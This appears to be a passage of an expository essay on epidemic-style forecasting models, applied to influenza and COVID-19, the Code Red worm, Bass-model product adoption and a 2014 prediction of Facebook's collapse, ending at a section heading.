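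Developers train pretrained time-series models on large collections of data from many fields, then apply them to influenza with little or no further training. PulseAugur's *Time Series Models Evaluated for US Influenza Forecasting* summarises a June 2026 comparison in which a combination of several such models did best. Pretraining helped most at longer horizons, especially when patterns in the training data resembled those of influenza. Methods based on language models did worse than the numerical ones. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that picks from a pool of forecasting models for each task, because no single model was best across the American and Chinese data its developers used. In a single, hand-picked case, the agent used 12 weeks of counts to forecast the rise of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official notice.

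Language models can use information that count data leave out. *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk* (BioTechniques) describes PandemicLLM, which takes in several kinds of data at once and which its developers hoped would cope better with new variants and policies. But such forecasters are usually trained once, on data from a fixed period, and the disease then changes. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tried to address this for COVID-19, across five periods with different variants, by keeping the trained model unchanged and giving it a memory of its earlier forecasts and their outcomes.

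*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* keeps the compartments and gives the language model a narrower job.

The 2026 paper covers a COVID-19 wave in autumn 2020 that included a second national lockdown. A language model estimates how much people of each age will meet next week, an epidemic model calculates the resulting infections, and the language model uses those to estimate contacts for the week after. The comparison model kept contacts at their last observed level, as most forecasters do with the transmission rate β. Letting contacts respond to infections improved forecasts of hospital admissions from 13 successive weeks, especially at longer horizons. The largest errors came when the government changed its restrictions in ways it had not yet announced.

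The modellers gave the language model only information available up to each forecast date. But a language model trained after 2020 probably had text about that lockdown in its training data, so a test on a later wave would be more convincing.

### AI systems that write the forecasting program

Google's Empirical Research Assistance system (ERA) uses a language model to write forecasting programs. It runs each program on past data and scores it, and a search procedure chooses which program the language model revises next. Aygün and colleagues report that scores stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs. They applied ERA to the COVID-19 hub's 2024–25 season after the fact. For each forecast date, the system selected a program by its score over the previous six weeks. The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble.

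They also had ERA combine pairs of existing methods. Most of the combinations that beat the ensemble included either an average of past seasons or the autoregressive model, and one successful pair combined the renewal model with the autoregressive one. The test covered only three forecast dates.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the forecasts and found another explanation for the improvement. ERA had used the corrected counts on file at the end of the season, which the hub's teams did not have at the time. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed:

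| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the counts barely changed, ERA and the ensemble performed equally well. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the improvement. Matching the ensemble is still an achievement for a program that no epidemiologist wrote, but the 11% gain came almost entirely from better data. Testing a compartmental model on a finished epidemic, as most modellers do, carries the same risk.

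Google then submitted real-time forecasts during the 2025–26 season, combining several ERA-written programs instead of using a single one. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the combination matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common winter lung infection. Bracher and Funk note that it topped all three leader boards, and Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, reports that the CDC's announcement put it first for influenza. This result is much stronger than the first because real-time forecasts cannot use later revisions to the data.

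The system's programs include both mechanistic and statistical models, so it does not settle which approach is better, but it does reduce the labour of building either kind. It still needs past data to score its programs against. It worked with scarce RSV data, but RSV returns every winter in much the same way.

### Vaccines, closures and new diseases

Compartmental modellers can fairly reply that forecasting hubs score the wrong thing. A health minister may want to know what happens if a vaccine arrives in October or schools close, and an autoregressive model fitted to winters without either event can't predict its effect. An SIR model can represent both, since vaccination lowers the starting susceptible share and closing schools lowers β.

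The projected benefit of a vaccine still depends on the parameters. If a fully protective vaccine reaches 20% of the five-day city before the epidemic, the peak falls from 15% of the population to 6.5%, and about 284,000 fewer people catch the disease. In the ten-day city, the same campaign lowers the peak from 30% to 17.5% and prevents about 238,000 infections. Before the peak, a forecaster cannot tell from case counts which city this is. The vaccine is worth having in both cases, and that conclusion is probably more reliable than the projected numbers.

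The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, gives several teams the same assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake with or without a new variant, and combines their projections for the months ahead. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emily Howerton and colleagues compared these projections with what happened. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant made the assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model's, and their intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should.

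That is a decent record, considerably better than the CDC's 2014 Ebola projection would suggest. But an official in the first week does not know whether the assumptions will hold for 22 weeks or five, and the score applies only to the scenario that came closest to reality. The difference between two scenarios, which is the reason for making them, goes largely untested because nobody can observe the same winter both with and without the vaccine.

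Long-range expert judgement has done no better. Before the 2024–25 winter, the CDC's experts thought influenza would probably peak no higher than it had a year earlier. That season was the first high-severity one since 2017–18, according to the CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. A year later, the combined peak of the three main respiratory diseases fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as expected, according to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

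A compartmental model can be run for a disease with no past seasons, which a statistical model would need for training. But the values of γ and the susceptible share then have to come from another disease or variant, as Omicron's infectious period came from Delta. Models without a mechanism are not a safe alternative, since the growth curves for the 2026 Ebola outbreak gave totals that were too low. For a new disease, early contact tracing and antibody surveys would help the compartmental model most, since they measure the quantities that a statistical model would otherwise learn from past epidemics.

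## The Code Red computer worm, 2001: parameters that could be worked out in advance

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Forecasters can count some of the quantities for a worm that contact tracing and antibody surveys measure for a disease. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software in under 14 hours. An equation with a single rate described most of that day's growth, and simple arithmetic gives the rate to within a factor of about two. The number of vulnerable machines was much harder to know beforehand.

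### Floppy disks and the first epidemic models of viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began applying epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991, when viruses spread mainly on floppy disks. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reviews that work. In their models, an infected computer has some chance each day of infecting another (the birth rate) and some chance of having the virus found and removed by its owner (the death rate). These rates correspond to β and γ in the SIR model, but here a cleaned computer can catch the virus again. If the birth rate is five times the death rate and computers mix evenly, the share of computers infected settles at 80%.

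Real viruses took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common reached only a small percentage of computers. White and colleagues attribute this to people sharing disks mostly within small groups. An infected computer then soon runs out of new ones to infect, and growth can be roughly linear instead of exponential.

Forecasters who assumed exponential growth did badly. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White fitted an exponential curve to data from three quarters of 1990 on virus incidents in a large group of business computers. The curve gave a doubling time of 4.7 months, close to the figures published in two industry surveys. It predicted a ninefold rise over the next five quarters, but incidents rose 2.5-fold.

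### One equation and one rate

Code Red grew exponentially at first because it contacted internet addresses at random, rather than spreading within a small group that it would soon have infected completely. The security researcher Stuart Staniford posted a model of its growth to a mailing list less than eight hours after the worm stopped spreading. In that message, *Code-Red* (2001), he called the work "late night, hasty math". It became the opening analysis of Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*.

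Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Then

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

This is the infection term of the SIR equations with no removal, so an infected machine stays infectious. K, which does the job of β, is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

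T is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Well before T, infections grow exponentially at the rate K. Well after T, the uninfected share shrinks at the same rate, which makes the curve symmetrical. If K is 1.8 per hour, infections double every 23 minutes at first, and the infected share climbs from 1% to 99% in about five hours.

The model has no γ, so it avoids the trade-off that made New York's Omicron wave so ambiguous. The early growth rate is K itself, and the forecaster doesn't need an infectious period estimated elsewhere. A final-size equation is also unnecessary, because the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

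### Calculating K

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, give the formula for a worm that picks addresses at random:

K = contact attempts per hour × N / 2³²

Here N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, was the number of possible internet addresses in 2001. The fraction N/2³² is the chance that a random attempt reaches a vulnerable machine. In a classroom example from Paxson (2017), *Malware*, a machine tries 250 addresses per unit of time and 2% of addresses are vulnerable, so its contact rate is 250 × 0.02 = 5.

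The number of vulnerable machines, N, was at least 359,000, or about one address in 12,000. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, observed roughly 11 attempts per second from each infected machine, which gives an initial growth rate, K, of 3.3 per hour. A forecaster who had only the worm's code would have got a lower figure. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, report that the worm made 99 attempts at a time and gave up on unanswered ones after 21 seconds. That gives at least 99/21, or 4.7, attempts per second, and a K of at least 1.4 per hour.

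Starting from one infected machine, the model reaches the halfway point after ln N / K hours, which is 3.9 hours with the higher K and 9 hours with the lower. The real worm took about six hours. A range this narrow would be very useful to a health department forecasting a new virus.

But the range depends on knowing N, and N came from counting the infected servers. Before July 19, a forecaster could have looked up a survey that found about 6 million web servers of the right type at the end of June. Zou and colleagues assumed that fewer than 2 million were online that day. If all 2 million had been vulnerable, even the lower contact rate would give K = 7.9 and a doubling time of five minutes. Nobody knew how many owners had installed the patch Microsoft released in June, much as nobody knows the susceptible share at the start of an influenza season.

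### How long the simple curve held

Staniford and colleagues did not calculate K. They fitted it to hourly counts of the attempts that reached one organisation's network, and got K = 1.8, T = 11.9 and a ceiling of 510,000 attempts an hour. Staniford's original message lists the counts, so we can set the curve beside them:

| Hour of the day | Attempts recorded | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17,000 | 3,000 |
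| 10 | 37,000 | 16,000 |
| 11 | 116,000 | 84,000 |
| 12 | 295,000 | 278,000 |
| 13 | 467,000 | 448,000 |
| 14 | 521,000 | 499,000 |
| 15 | 514,000 | 508,000 |
| 16 | 514,000 | 510,000 |

Before the outbreak, the network was receiving about 13,000 unrelated attempts an hour. With those subtracted, the curve is about 30% too low at hour 10, 18% too low at hour 11, and within 2% from hour 12 onwards. It fits much more closely than Kermack and McKendrick's curve for Bombay, which also had three adjustable numbers.

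Moore, Shannon and Brown, of the San Diego internet measurement group CAIDA, had better data. They watched about 1/256 of all internet addresses and recorded the first attempt from each infected machine. They counted 359,104 infected machines, which they treat as a lower bound. Growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, and a curve with K = 1.6 fitted it reasonably well. That curve implies a peak of about 2,400 new infections a minute. They observed a peak of about 2,000, but lost part of their data around that time.

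The simple model worked for roughly the first ten hours. Infection attempts then fell steadily from 20:00 UTC until midnight, when the worm stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to. The model could not reproduce this decline because the number of infected machines in it can never fall.

### Patches and congestion

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. People cleaned infected machines and patched vulnerable ones, and the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers, which slowed every infected machine's search for new targets. Their two-factor model adds both. With s, i and j for the shares of machines that are susceptible, infectious and ever infected, and q for the share that people patched before the worm arrived, it is

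ds/dt = −β(t)si − dq/dt

di/dt = β(t)si − γi

dq/dt = μsj

β(t) = β₀(1 − i)^η

The second equation is the SIR equation with a changing β. In the third, patching speeds up as more machines have been infected, because more people have heard about the worm. In the fourth, the contact rate β falls as infectious machines fill the network. Zou and colleagues set η at 3, so β drops to an eighth of its starting value when half of all machines are infectious.

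With these additions, the modelled number of infectious machines rises, peaks and declines, and matches the observed counts well from noon to midnight. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found nearly every vulnerable machine by about 19:00 UTC, but in the two-factor model it had found only about 60% of them. Both models reproduce the levelling off, so an official could not tell from the counts alone whether the worm had run out of targets or whether another 40% were still at risk.

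The two-factor model's better fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zou and colleagues chose five parameters to match one day's curve. CAIDA's data show that more than 150,000 machines had stopped probing before midnight. But Moore, Shannon and Brown found that most machines stopped in the last hour before midnight, which they attribute mainly to the programmed stop. Their August data also suggest a cause that the model leaves out. Many infected machines seem to have been office computers that people switched off when they went home, and 20:00 UTC is 4 p.m. in New York.

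The patching term resembles the behavioural responses in the COVID-19 models, and leaving it out causes the same error. Zou and colleagues warn that the simple model will always overestimate a worm's spread. Congestion is different because it slows the worm without anyone having to notice the outbreak or respond to it.

Slammer, a later worm, shows the effect of congestion almost separately from that of patching. It appeared in January 2003. According to Paxson, it infected more than 75,000 machines within ten minutes and doubled every 8.5 seconds at its fastest. Few people could have patched anything in that time, but its growth still fell below the S-shaped curve once infected machines were making 55 million infection attempts a second and the networks had no capacity left.

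### The restart on August 1

Code Red was due to start spreading again on August 1. By then, unlike in July, forecasters knew roughly how many machines had been vulnerable, and CAIDA was testing a sample of them every day to see how many had been patched. On July 30, claffy (2001) warned network operators in the message *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected again within a few hours of the restart. CAIDA later counted about 275,000 on the first day.

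This forecast was published before the event, and its number was right. Its timing was too early, since new infections peaked about 14 hours after the restart. It seems to have been based on the July total and the patching survey, and the message contained no equation.

Staniford applied the model while the worm was still growing exponentially, and measured a K of about 0.7, which means infections were doubling about every hour. K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so if the worm's contact attempts are unchanged, slower early growth means fewer vulnerable machines. *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001) reports that this let him predict roughly when growth would level off and how many machines the worm would reach compared with July. He posted this only after growth had levelled off, so readers have to take his word that he made the prediction beforehand.

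The relative size was probably wrong in any case. A fall in K from 1.8 to 0.7 implies a little under 40% as many vulnerable machines, or about 140,000 if July's total was 359,000. CAIDA counted nearly twice that, and its survey found that only about 32% of the July victims had been patched before the restart. The July count stopped at midnight and may have missed many vulnerable machines, which would explain part of the gap. The worm's program had not changed, but some internet providers had blocked its traffic, so each infected machine probably reached fewer targets than in July. The formula for K ignores this blocking because it assumes that every attempt gets through.

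### Forecasting the next worm

Most later work used these models to describe past worms or to explore hypothetical ones. *Internet Quarantine*, which took the second approach, found that an automatic defence would have to react within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths to contain a worm like Code Red. In 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but 80% in the outbreak at the 95th percentile. The difference came from chance contacts in the first minutes, which the equation for *a* leaves out.

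Staniford and colleagues also warned in 2002 that a better-designed worm could infect most of the vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour. The Slammer worm did so in January 2003. The warning was a successful scenario projection, although it gave no date or number of victims.

The closest thing to a working forecasting system came from Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*. They used a Kalman filter, the family of methods that Shaman and Karspeck applied to influenza, to estimate the growth rate from the unwanted traffic reaching unused addresses. A steady positive growth rate signals a worm, while ordinary background noise has no consistent trend. Rearranging the formula for K then gives the number of vulnerable machines:

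N = K × 2³² / contact attempts per hour

For Code Red, K = 1.8 gives N = 195,000 at 11 attempts a second and N = 456,000 at 4.7. A forecaster could have made these estimates in the middle of the exponential phase, before growth slowed.

Zou, Gao and colleagues tested the filter only on simulations of Code Red and Slammer. It detected the worm when 1–2% of vulnerable machines were infected. The system needs monitors in many places. Rohloff and Basar prove that passive monitoring of local addresses alone cannot detect such a worm quickly without many false alarms.

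If a warning went out when 1% of vulnerable machines were infected, it would come about two and a half hours before half were infected at Code Red's speed, but less than a minute before at Slammer's fastest rate.

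## Colour television and the Bass model of new products

The curve that fitted Code Red also describes how a new product spreads if owners encourage others to buy. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher at Purdue University, worked out the standard version, which forecasters now use for solar panels and electric cars. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he tested it on the sales histories of eleven products and then forecast colour television sales, which were booming at the time.

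The Bass model covers only first purchases, so it leaves out replacements and second sets. It also treats adoption as permanent, which is a safer assumption for televisions than for subscriptions or social networks.

### Buying because others have bought

Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. Someone who has not yet bought does so at a rate of p + qF per year, so

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

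The coefficient of imitation, q, corresponds to the transmission rate because it measures how strongly existing owners influence everyone else. The coefficient of innovation, p, accounts for people who buy without that influence, perhaps because they saw an advertisement.

If p is zero, the equation becomes dF/dt = qF(1 − F), the Code Red equation for an epidemic without recovery, with q in place of K. Growth then needs a first case, because F stays at zero if it starts there. With p above zero, sales can begin before anyone owns the product. In disease terms, p is a constant risk of catching the infection from outside the population.

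The forecaster also has to supply m, the number of people who will ever buy. Every product in the model eventually reaches its whole market, so a flop can appear only as a small m, or as values of p and q so low that sales take decades.

Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the solution and the date of the sales peak:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

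peak time = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Annual sales peak at m(p + q)²/(4q). The sales curve is the same symmetrical bell that Kermack and McKendrick fitted to the Bombay deaths, except that it begins abruptly at launch.

Take a market of a million households with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. At launch, people buy at a rate of 30,000 a year, all of them without any influence from owners. Imitation soon adds to this, and first-year sales come to about 36,000. After 1.9 years, when 7.9% of the market has bought, imitation accounts for half of new sales. The peak comes at

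ln(0.38/0.03) / 0.41 = 2.54 / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

when sales are running at 0.41²/(4 × 0.38), or 11% of the market a year. That is about 111,000 sets, and 46% of the market already owns one. Over the product's whole life, only about a fifth of buyers buy because of p.

A good fit to the Bass model does not show that people imitate each other. If a product gets cheaper every year and households differ in income, its cumulative sales can follow an S-shaped curve without any imitation, much as hot weather could have produced the bell-shaped curve of plague deaths in Bombay.

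### The colour television forecast

Bass fitted the model to the first few years of colour television sales and forecast that they would peak in 1968, at a little under 7 million sets a year. Predicting a peak at all was unusual. The blog post *Color TV's 60th anniversary* (2011) lists the number of American households with a colour set, which rose from 1.62 million in January 1964 to 9.51 million in January 1967, or by about 80% a year. In November 1966, *The Color Television Industry* (Ward, 1966) forecast output of 4.5 to 4.7 million sets that year, held back by shortages of labour, materials and tubes. It projected sales of 6.5 to 7.0 million for 1967 and said that volume could rise further.

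The boom slowed in 1967. The number of households with a colour set rose by 4.6 million, only 8% more than it had risen the year before. According to Time, the industry cut its estimates by a million sets, and people in the trade blamed tight money, a possible tax increase and the high price of colour. By January 1969, 19.2 million households had a set. Growth of 80% a year from January 1967 would have given about 31 million.

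In September 1968 the trade magazine Mart (1968) forecast sales of 6 million colour sets for the year. If that was about right, Bass's forecast was 10–15% too high. But Bass was right that rapid growth was nearly over, which mattered more to a manufacturer deciding whether to build another factory.

Luck probably helped Bass forecast when colour television sales would peak. Bemmaor and Lee (2001), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, fitted the Bass model to as many as 17 years of colour television data. Sales peaked in the fifth year, but the fitted model put the peak 7.1 to 7.7 years after the start, more than two years late, even when it had data from long after the peak. Bass, with only a few years of sales, was within about a year.

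The 1969 equation also leaves out price. Time reported that Philco-Ford offered a set for $299 and that its sales rose 65% in the first half of the year, against the general trend. In 1994 Bass and others published an extended version that multiplies p + qF by a factor that depends on price changes and other influences, so a forecaster needs to know future prices to use it.

### Choosing the values before launch

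Before a product launches, there are no sales data for estimating the Bass model's parameters. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers, lists two ways to choose their values by judgement: using similar earlier products, and asking potential customers whether they intend to buy.

The values in the example, 0.03 and 0.38, are averages that marketers often use when they have no better estimates. They come from a 1990 meta-analysis by Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann. The values for individual products vary widely. Among the nine innovations for which Bemmaor and Lee had annual data, the final estimates of p ranged from 0.000006 to 0.03, and those of q from 0.24 to 0.93. The sales peak comes 7.7 years after launch with colour television's values and 30 years after launch with air conditioners' values. Both products are expensive electrical goods for the home, so a forecaster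 in the early 1960s could reasonably have used air conditioners' values to forecast sales of colour television.

The method can work. In 1992, two years before an American satellite television service began, forecasters planning its launch chose parameters partly from a survey of intentions and partly by "guessing by analogy". Their own account, *DIRECTV*, judges the forecast "quite good" against subscriptions from 1994 to 1999, though firms have less reason to publish forecasts that fail. *Technology diffusion* uses a closer analogy, the spread of barcode scanners in American shops, to estimate that retailers would need at least seven or eight years to adopt scanners that read radio tags.

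Market size is harder than p or q to borrow from another product, since the number of people who bought a barcode scanner is little help in estimating how many will buy a car. *Long-term forecasting of the impact of EV home charging* forecasts the number of electric cars in Egypt, which had only 4,917 in 2023. It runs the Bass model with five market sizes, from 10% to 50% of an expected six million vehicles. If p and q stay the same, the largest forecast is five times the smallest in every year. This presents the uncertainty fairly, but an electricity company still has to choose one forecast.

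Sometimes the model mostly reproduces other people's forecasts. In *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025) projected sales of automated cars to 2050. They took p from studies of earlier car technologies, setting it at 0.002 for every level of automation. They then adjusted q until the curve passed through published projections, such as 8% of new cars in 2030 for vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions. Of the seven experts who reviewed the result, one thought a share of about 40% in 2025 for the simpler driver-assistance systems was too ambitious and suggested 25–30%. Several doubted that fully automated cars would reach the market as early as assumed, and Duboz and colleagues moved the year in which these cars make up 1% of sales from 2040 to 2045. The Bass equation draws a smooth curve between such judgements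 but is not independent evidence for them.

### Estimates that move as sales come in

Once a product is on sale, the forecaster can estimate all three parameters from the data. Bass's original method rewrites the model as

next year's sales = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

where S is the number of buyers so far. An ordinary regression gives the three coefficients, and simple algebra turns them into p, q and m. Many researchers now fit the S-shaped curve directly by least squares.

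Only the S² term makes sales slow down, and it is small while S is small. Early sales therefore determine pm and q − p fairly well but contain little information about m. Compare the million-household market with one of two million, in which p is 0.015 and q is 0.365, so that pm and q − p are unchanged:

| Year | Sales, market of 1 million | Sales, market of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
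| 2 | 49,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 65,000 | 69,000 |
| 5 | 98,000 | 119,000 |
| 9 | 89,000 | 197,000 |

After three years the two products differ by about 5%, a gap that a recession or a late shipment could easily hide. In the ninth year, one is past its peak and the other is selling more than twice as fast.

If the launch date is known, perfect data would determine the Bass model's three parameters from the height, width and date of the sales curve. The problem is practical identifiability, as it was for New York's Omicron wave before its peak.

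In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step, and found that the errors follow a pattern. On average, when the recorded number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. The estimated market size also tended to be close to the latest number of adopters, as if the market were always nearly full.

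The same drift could appear if populations grew or prices fell and the forecaster left these changes out. So Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated sales from the Bass model itself, with random noise added, and the estimates moved by about the same amounts. Under conditions typical of marketing data, m could be 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations, and how far the market still was from its ceiling. They attribute the bias to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little variety to pin down a model this complex.

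Colour television shows the drift even after the peak. These are some of Bemmaor and Lee's estimates:

| Years of data | p | q | Market size | Peak, years after start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0286 | 0.280 | 90% | 7.4 |
| 13 | 0.0288 | 0.298 | 86% | 7.1 |
| 15 | 0.0290 | 0.285 | 88% | 7.3 |
| 17 | 0.0299 | 0.244 | 95% | 7.7 |

From the thirteenth year on, the estimate of m grows and q shrinks with each year of data, as Van den Bulte and Lilien would expect. Between the first and last estimates for the twelve innovations in the appendix, however, only seven moved this way. The other five, including air conditioners and ultrasound scanners, moved the opposite way. Bemmaor and Lee attribute the difference to skew. If the data are more skewed to the right than a Bass curve, which they associate with a more varied population, the estimates of m and p fall and q rises as data arrive. If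 the data are more skewed to the left, the estimates drift as Van den Bulte and Lilien found. A forecaster therefore can't add a standard correction to m, because the sign of the correction depends on the shape of a curve that is still incomplete.

Two recent studies of home solar panels ran into the same difficulty. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), the fitted ceiling is only 6% above the 112,086 installations recorded by May 2024, and the paper concludes that growth is quickly approaching saturation. That may be right, but a Bass fit also tends to put the ceiling just above the latest total when the market still has room to grow. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) reports p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 from quarterly data, which would put the peak about 24 years after the start. Its forecasts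 for later quarters were off by 47% on average, which the paper attributes to the market being at an early stage, before an S-shape had appeared. A model of individual households' decisions was off by 16%.

More complicated equations do not reliably help. When Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model more flexible for six innovations, the drift got larger. Bemmaor and Lee's more flexible model fitted past data better than the Bass model, but its average error three periods ahead was 17% larger, a difference due entirely to one of the two records for hybrid corn.

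Langrené and colleagues describe other estimation methods, including Kalman filters like those used for influenza and Bayesian priors based on earlier products. They also cite a 2004 study in which genetic algorithms, which search by keeping and recombining the best guesses, beat both methods on sales data from before the peak. A better search helps when least squares stops at the wrong answer, but no search can reliably identify the number of buyers when one million and two million fit the data almost equally well. A prior can help distinguish them, but only by adding information from other products, such as air conditioners, whose sales may follow a different pattern.

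### Forecasts for AI

Few researchers have fitted such models to the spread of artificial intelligence, as *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) points out. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses the logistic curve, which is the Bass model with p = 0, for AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. For the first of its tiers, the paper chooses a growth rate of 0.85 a year as a compromise between outside estimates. Nine years of survey data on companies' use of any kind of AI give 0.25, and the fastest phase of adding agents to business software gives about 2.1. Going from 1% to 50% of the eventual market takes 18 years at the lowest rate, 5 at the chosen one and 2 at the highest.

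Other forecasters assume that a new technology will spread about as fast as earlier ones did, without fitting p and q. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) compares generative AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which reached 40–50% of workers within about a decade. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, 26% of American workers used generative AI at work, a somewhat higher share than the earlier technologies had reached at the same point. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated the trend in adoption times and estimated a median of about ten years for a technology launched in 2022, varying by about five years depending on whether the threshold is 10% or 70% of people. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by a tenth of Americans.

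## The 2014 forecast that Facebook would collapse

Researchers treated ideas as infections before Bass applied similar equations to televisions. In 1964 William Goffman and Vaun Newill proposed in *Nature* that ideas spread like diseases, with an infectious group who hold an idea and a susceptible group who might take it up. In the same year Daryl Daley and David Kendall published a model in which people stop repeating a rumour once they meet someone who already knows it. In a large population, the rumour dies out after about 80% of people have heard it, however fast they talk. Both papers were theoretical, and neither forecast how far any particular idea or rumour would spread.

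Two Princeton graduate students, Cannarella and Spechler (2014), predicted in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Facebook grew throughout those years.

### Leaving as an infection

Unlike the Bass model, the SIR model can describe a social network that rises and falls, if the infectious are the active users and the removed are the people who have quit. But in the SIR model, users quit at a constant rate γ, whatever anyone else does. Cannarella and Spechler thought this was wrong, because nobody joins a social network intending to leave after a set time. They expected users to lose interest when their friends did, and cited research showing that mobile phone customers were more likely to leave if their contacts had left.

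They therefore made leaving contagious too. Let s be the share of people who could still join, i the share who are active users, and x the share who have left or never wanted to join. Then

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − νix

dx/dt = νix

They called this the infectious recovery SIR model, or irSIR. An active user's chance of leaving in a given week is about νx, where ν is the abandonment rate and x is the fraction of people who have already left. With the value they found for MySpace, 0.027 per week, that chance is 0.03% when 1% of people have left and 1.3% when half have.

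If x is empty at the start, nobody ever leaves and the whole population ends up on the network. If x starts with even one person, it can only grow, and the network eventually empties. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that every social network in their model must decline.

### From MySpace to Facebook

Social media companies own the detailed data on their users' activity, so Cannarella and Spechler used Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to its busiest week. They argued that searches measure interest better than registered accounts do, since a dormant account produces no searches. As a precedent, they cited Google's estimates of influenza from search data, which had been badly wrong in January 2013.

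The test case was MySpace, which was founded in 2003, peaked in 2008 with 75.9 million monthly visitors in the United States, and had faded by 2011. Searches for "MySpace" followed roughly that course. The ordinary SIR model fitted the search data poorly, and the irSIR model cut the squared error by about three-quarters.

The MySpace fit showed that the equations could describe a collapse that had already happened, but not that they could forecast one, because it used data from the whole rise and fall. A stricter test would have fitted the model only to data up to the 2008 peak and checked whether it predicted what came next.

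Searches for "Facebook" had started to fall in 2013. Cannarella and Spechler fitted β, ν and the starting sizes of the three groups to the search data by least squares. They also reported the earliest and latest collapses among curves whose squared error was at most 15% worse than the best. The fourth row of the table converts the starting share into people, assuming the model's population is the 1.2 billion users Facebook had when the paper appeared.

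| | Earliest collapse | Best fit | Latest collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment rate ν, per week | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Joining rate β, per week | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Starting share in x | 1 in a billion | 2.4 in a million | 410 in a million |
| The same share of 1.2 billion people | 1 | 2,800 | 490,000 |
| Falls to 20% of peak | July 2014 | January 2015 | February 2016 |

The joining rate hardly varies, because eight years of growth data determined it well. The abandonment rate varies threefold, and the number of people who opposed Facebook in January 2004 ranges from 1 to 500,000. A higher abandonment rate with fewer initial opponents gives nearly the same curve up to 2013, much as β and γ traded off in New York's Omicron wave.

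The table's dates are also earlier than the paper's conclusion, which gives 2015 to 2017. Newspapers mostly reported the later date.

Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that the predicted decline depended only on the search data after 2012, and that without it a curve in which Facebook stayed the same size forever would fit too. They had also adjusted that data. In October 2012 the figures for "Facebook" jumped by about 20% within a week. They attributed this to a change in Google's search algorithm, although they knew of no public explanation of how it would affect the data, and multiplied every later figure by 0.804. Because this scaled every week equally, it did not create the fall during 2013, but it lowered all of that year's figures relative to earlier years.

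The paper grew out of a talk at a 2012 Princeton symposium, and the talk's title already mentioned "the demise of Facebook". The idea of a demise therefore came before the year of falling searches for Facebook that the paper used to date it.

### Facebook's reply

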